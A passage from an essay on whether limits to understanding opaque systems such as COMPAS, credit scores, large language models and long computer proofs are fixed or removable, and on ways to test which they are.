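Chromik and colleagues conclude that people will "most likely never" correctly predict complex models of this kind. But their participants had at most ten minutes to explore the model. The model used seven facts about each borrower, five with two possible values, one with three and one with four, so there were only 384 possible combinations. Anyone with a printed list of the model's predictions for all 384 could have answered all eight questions correctly.

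More time may also have helped. The supervised participants explored the table for 9.8 minutes on average, compared with 3.8 minutes for the online workers, and their predictions were closer to the model's. But the groups also came from different places, and only one had a supervisor to encourage them. One participant thought he would understand the model much better if he could do the task again. Giving the same people a second session would have tested whether more time helps.

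If people succeed with better aids or more time, the earlier conditions were the obstacle. But this test can mislead, because someone with a printed list of a lending model's answers can predict each one by looking it up, without knowing why the model gives it. The investigator should let her keep the list, then ask her to explain why the model treats two similar borrowers differently.

### Change the object but keep its function

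Researchers may also be able to replace the opaque system with a transparent one that does the same job. The three rules for predicting rearrest were about as accurate as COMPAS, so courts don't have to accept an opaque score to get that accuracy. If a replacement works, the opacity was a design choice or a new method has made it unnecessary.

Finding a replacement that people can understand doesn't show that anyone could understand the original. If mathematicians confirm Masullo's draft, they may learn why the Riemann hypothesis is true and still not know how Claude's proof works. The replacement may also not do quite the same job as the original, since two equally accurate models can be wrong about different people.

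A replacement doesn't always have to be small. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested 1,250 people on 25 ways of ranking political posts on social media. Each participant saw a feed that one algorithm had ranked, then predicted which of two new posts it would place higher. Popowski and colleagues expected people to succeed only if the algorithm met three conditions:

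- People already know the concept it uses.
- They can think of it as a single concept.
- The algorithm applies the concept much as they would.

People predicted best when an algorithm met all three conditions, even if it used a large language model. When it failed one, they did little better than chance, even if it only counted certain words. A developer might therefore make a model more predictable by changing what it detects, without making it smaller. But someone can predict which posts a language model will label political without knowing anything about how it classifies them. An engineer who wants to repair the network has to know much more.

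### Change the rules and incentives

A limit on understanding is social if changing a rule or an incentive removes it. A court could test this by ordering Northpointe to reveal its formula, and a university could test it by promoting people who explain proofs.

Disclosure doesn't always lead to understanding, though. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) describes an experiment in which participants who saw a model's full architecture found it hard to understand and also thought it lacked detail. A regulator who only checked that a company had sent the documents would have missed this. Rewards can also fail, because a company that earns money from satisfying explanations has a reason to produce them whether or not they are accurate. The regulator should test whether people who receive an explanation can predict new cases.

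A reform may fail because people still lack something else, such as training. The effect of a successful reform is also hard to isolate, because legislatures usually change the rules for everyone at once. A state could instead require disclosure in half its counties for the first year, then compare how well defence lawyers in the two groups of counties can predict and challenge the scores.

### Ask for a theorem and read its quantifiers

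The order of quantifiers, words such as "every" and "some", can change what a theorem means. If no single key opens every door in a town, each door may still have its own key. Similarly, Rice's theorem leaves open whether people can explain each program with its own method.

A theorem would establish a fixed limit for a particular network if it ruled out every explanation of that network that people could use, whatever tools they had. Its definition of "explanation" would also have to match what people need.

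Proofs that an explanation method works need the same care. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023) notes that SHAP, the method behind Chromik and colleagues' table, provably gives the right answer for models that add up a separate contribution from each input. This does not guarantee the right answer for the more complicated models that people most want explained. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) separates a model's formal properties, which researchers can check mathematically, from what people can do with the model, which researchers have to test with people.

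### Why one success counts for more than many failures

If someone really does come to understand a system, that disproves the claim that nobody ever could. Repeated failures can't prove the claim, because the next reader might succeed, or someone might succeed with a new tool.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* holds that user studies can disprove the claim that a human can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. They can if the claim specifies the people and conditions, such as loan officers with an hour to study. But even if a thousand loan officers failed, someone with better training or another century of mathematics to draw on might succeed.

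Failed attempts to understand a system are still evidence that the limit is fixed. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that people can understand the system, and that if they can, each serious attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success. After ten independent failures, she should put the chance that people can understand it at about 10 per cent. But if all ten teams lacked the same concept, they may have failed for the same reason. If their attempts count as only one, she should put the chance at about 44 per cent. People who want to show that a limit is probably fixed should therefore try very different approaches instead of repeating one.

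A success counts against a supposed limit only if the understanding is real. People often overestimate how well they understand things, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. The success must also address the specific limit claimed. Explaining six neurons refutes the claim that nobody can explain any part of a language model, but not the claim that nobody can explain the whole model.

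### The cases side by side

| Case | Change the reader | Change the aids and time | Change the object | Change the rules and incentives | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score | Untried | Untried | Three rules predict about as well | Formula still secret | None |
| Austrian credit score | Untried | Untried | Untried | EU court requires an explanation | None |
| Large language models | Specialists explain some parts | AI tools describe many neurons, but nobody can explain a whole model | Sparse models are easier to read, but small | Calls for more funding | Some searches for circuits are hard in the worst case |
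| AlphaZero's chess ideas | Four grandmasters improved, with no control group | Untried | Untried | Untried | None |
| Riemann proof | Volunteers have started on it | Programs confirm it but don't explain it | A 940-page draft awaits confirmation | Proposals to credit explainers | None that shows it must be long |
| 200-terabyte colouring proof | 100,000 readers would need 500 years | Only computers can get through it | No short proof known | Untried | None that rules out a short proof |
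| Random rule for ten yes-or-no questions | No help | People can list all 1,024 decisions, but usually not shorten the list much | A simpler rule would decide differently | No help | Almost no such rule has a much shorter exact description |

For COMPAS and the Austrian score, the obvious next step is to let someone outside the company examine the calculation. This wouldn't help with the Riemann proof, because Alpöge has already published every line. People still need to read the proof, and perhaps to find a missing definition.

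Skilled readers have studied language models for years with improving tools, and some models have public weights, yet people can explain only parts of them. The chess experiment is the only case in the table where people seem to have learned something new from a machine, but the researchers chose ideas that looked teachable. The random rule, which no lender would want to use, is the only case with a theorem that applies to every reader.

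### Cost, institutions and the public

One objection to the distinction is that some limits would cost so much to remove that they might as well be fixed. If a reader costs $100,000 a year, the thirty reader-years needed for the Riemann proof, at the disputed page count, would cost $3 million. The colouring proof would take 50 million reader-years, or $5 trillion. Nobody will pay that, and a defendant who will be sentenced next week can't wait for a cheaper method.

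When a decision can't wait, a limit that is too expensive to overcome might as well be fixed. But a better tool could lower the cost, whereas a truly fixed limit would remain. If an organization decides not to spend $3 million on understanding a system, it would be more honest to say so than to say that nobody can understand it, because others could then question the decision.

Another objection is that all understanding depends on institutions, so every limit is social. Keil's work gives this some support. In *Folkscience* (2003), he argues that people know far less about how things work than they think, and manage partly by relying on those who know more. He adds in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010) that scientists may be similar, and that science succeeds because they learn to build on one another's understanding.

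But a limit that institutions affect is social only if changing those institutions would remove it. Institutions can be necessary for understanding without being enough, so improving them may not remove the limit. Newton, for example, needed books and teachers, but they didn't supply his theory.

A limit may also be removable for experts but not for the public. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* reports an international survey in which over 70 per cent of people said they could explain climate change, but only 41 per cent could pick the correct definition and explanation from a few choices. If so many people struggle with a subject that schools and newspapers cover often, few are likely to understand a neural network, however good the explanations become.

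This is a reason to name the people who are supposed to understand, and to test them. Whether the public needs to understand depends on the purpose. Passengers can rely on engineers who understand an aircraft, provided someone independent checks the engineers' work. In CK's case, an expert who understood her score could help her, but the company owed her an explanation she could use herself.
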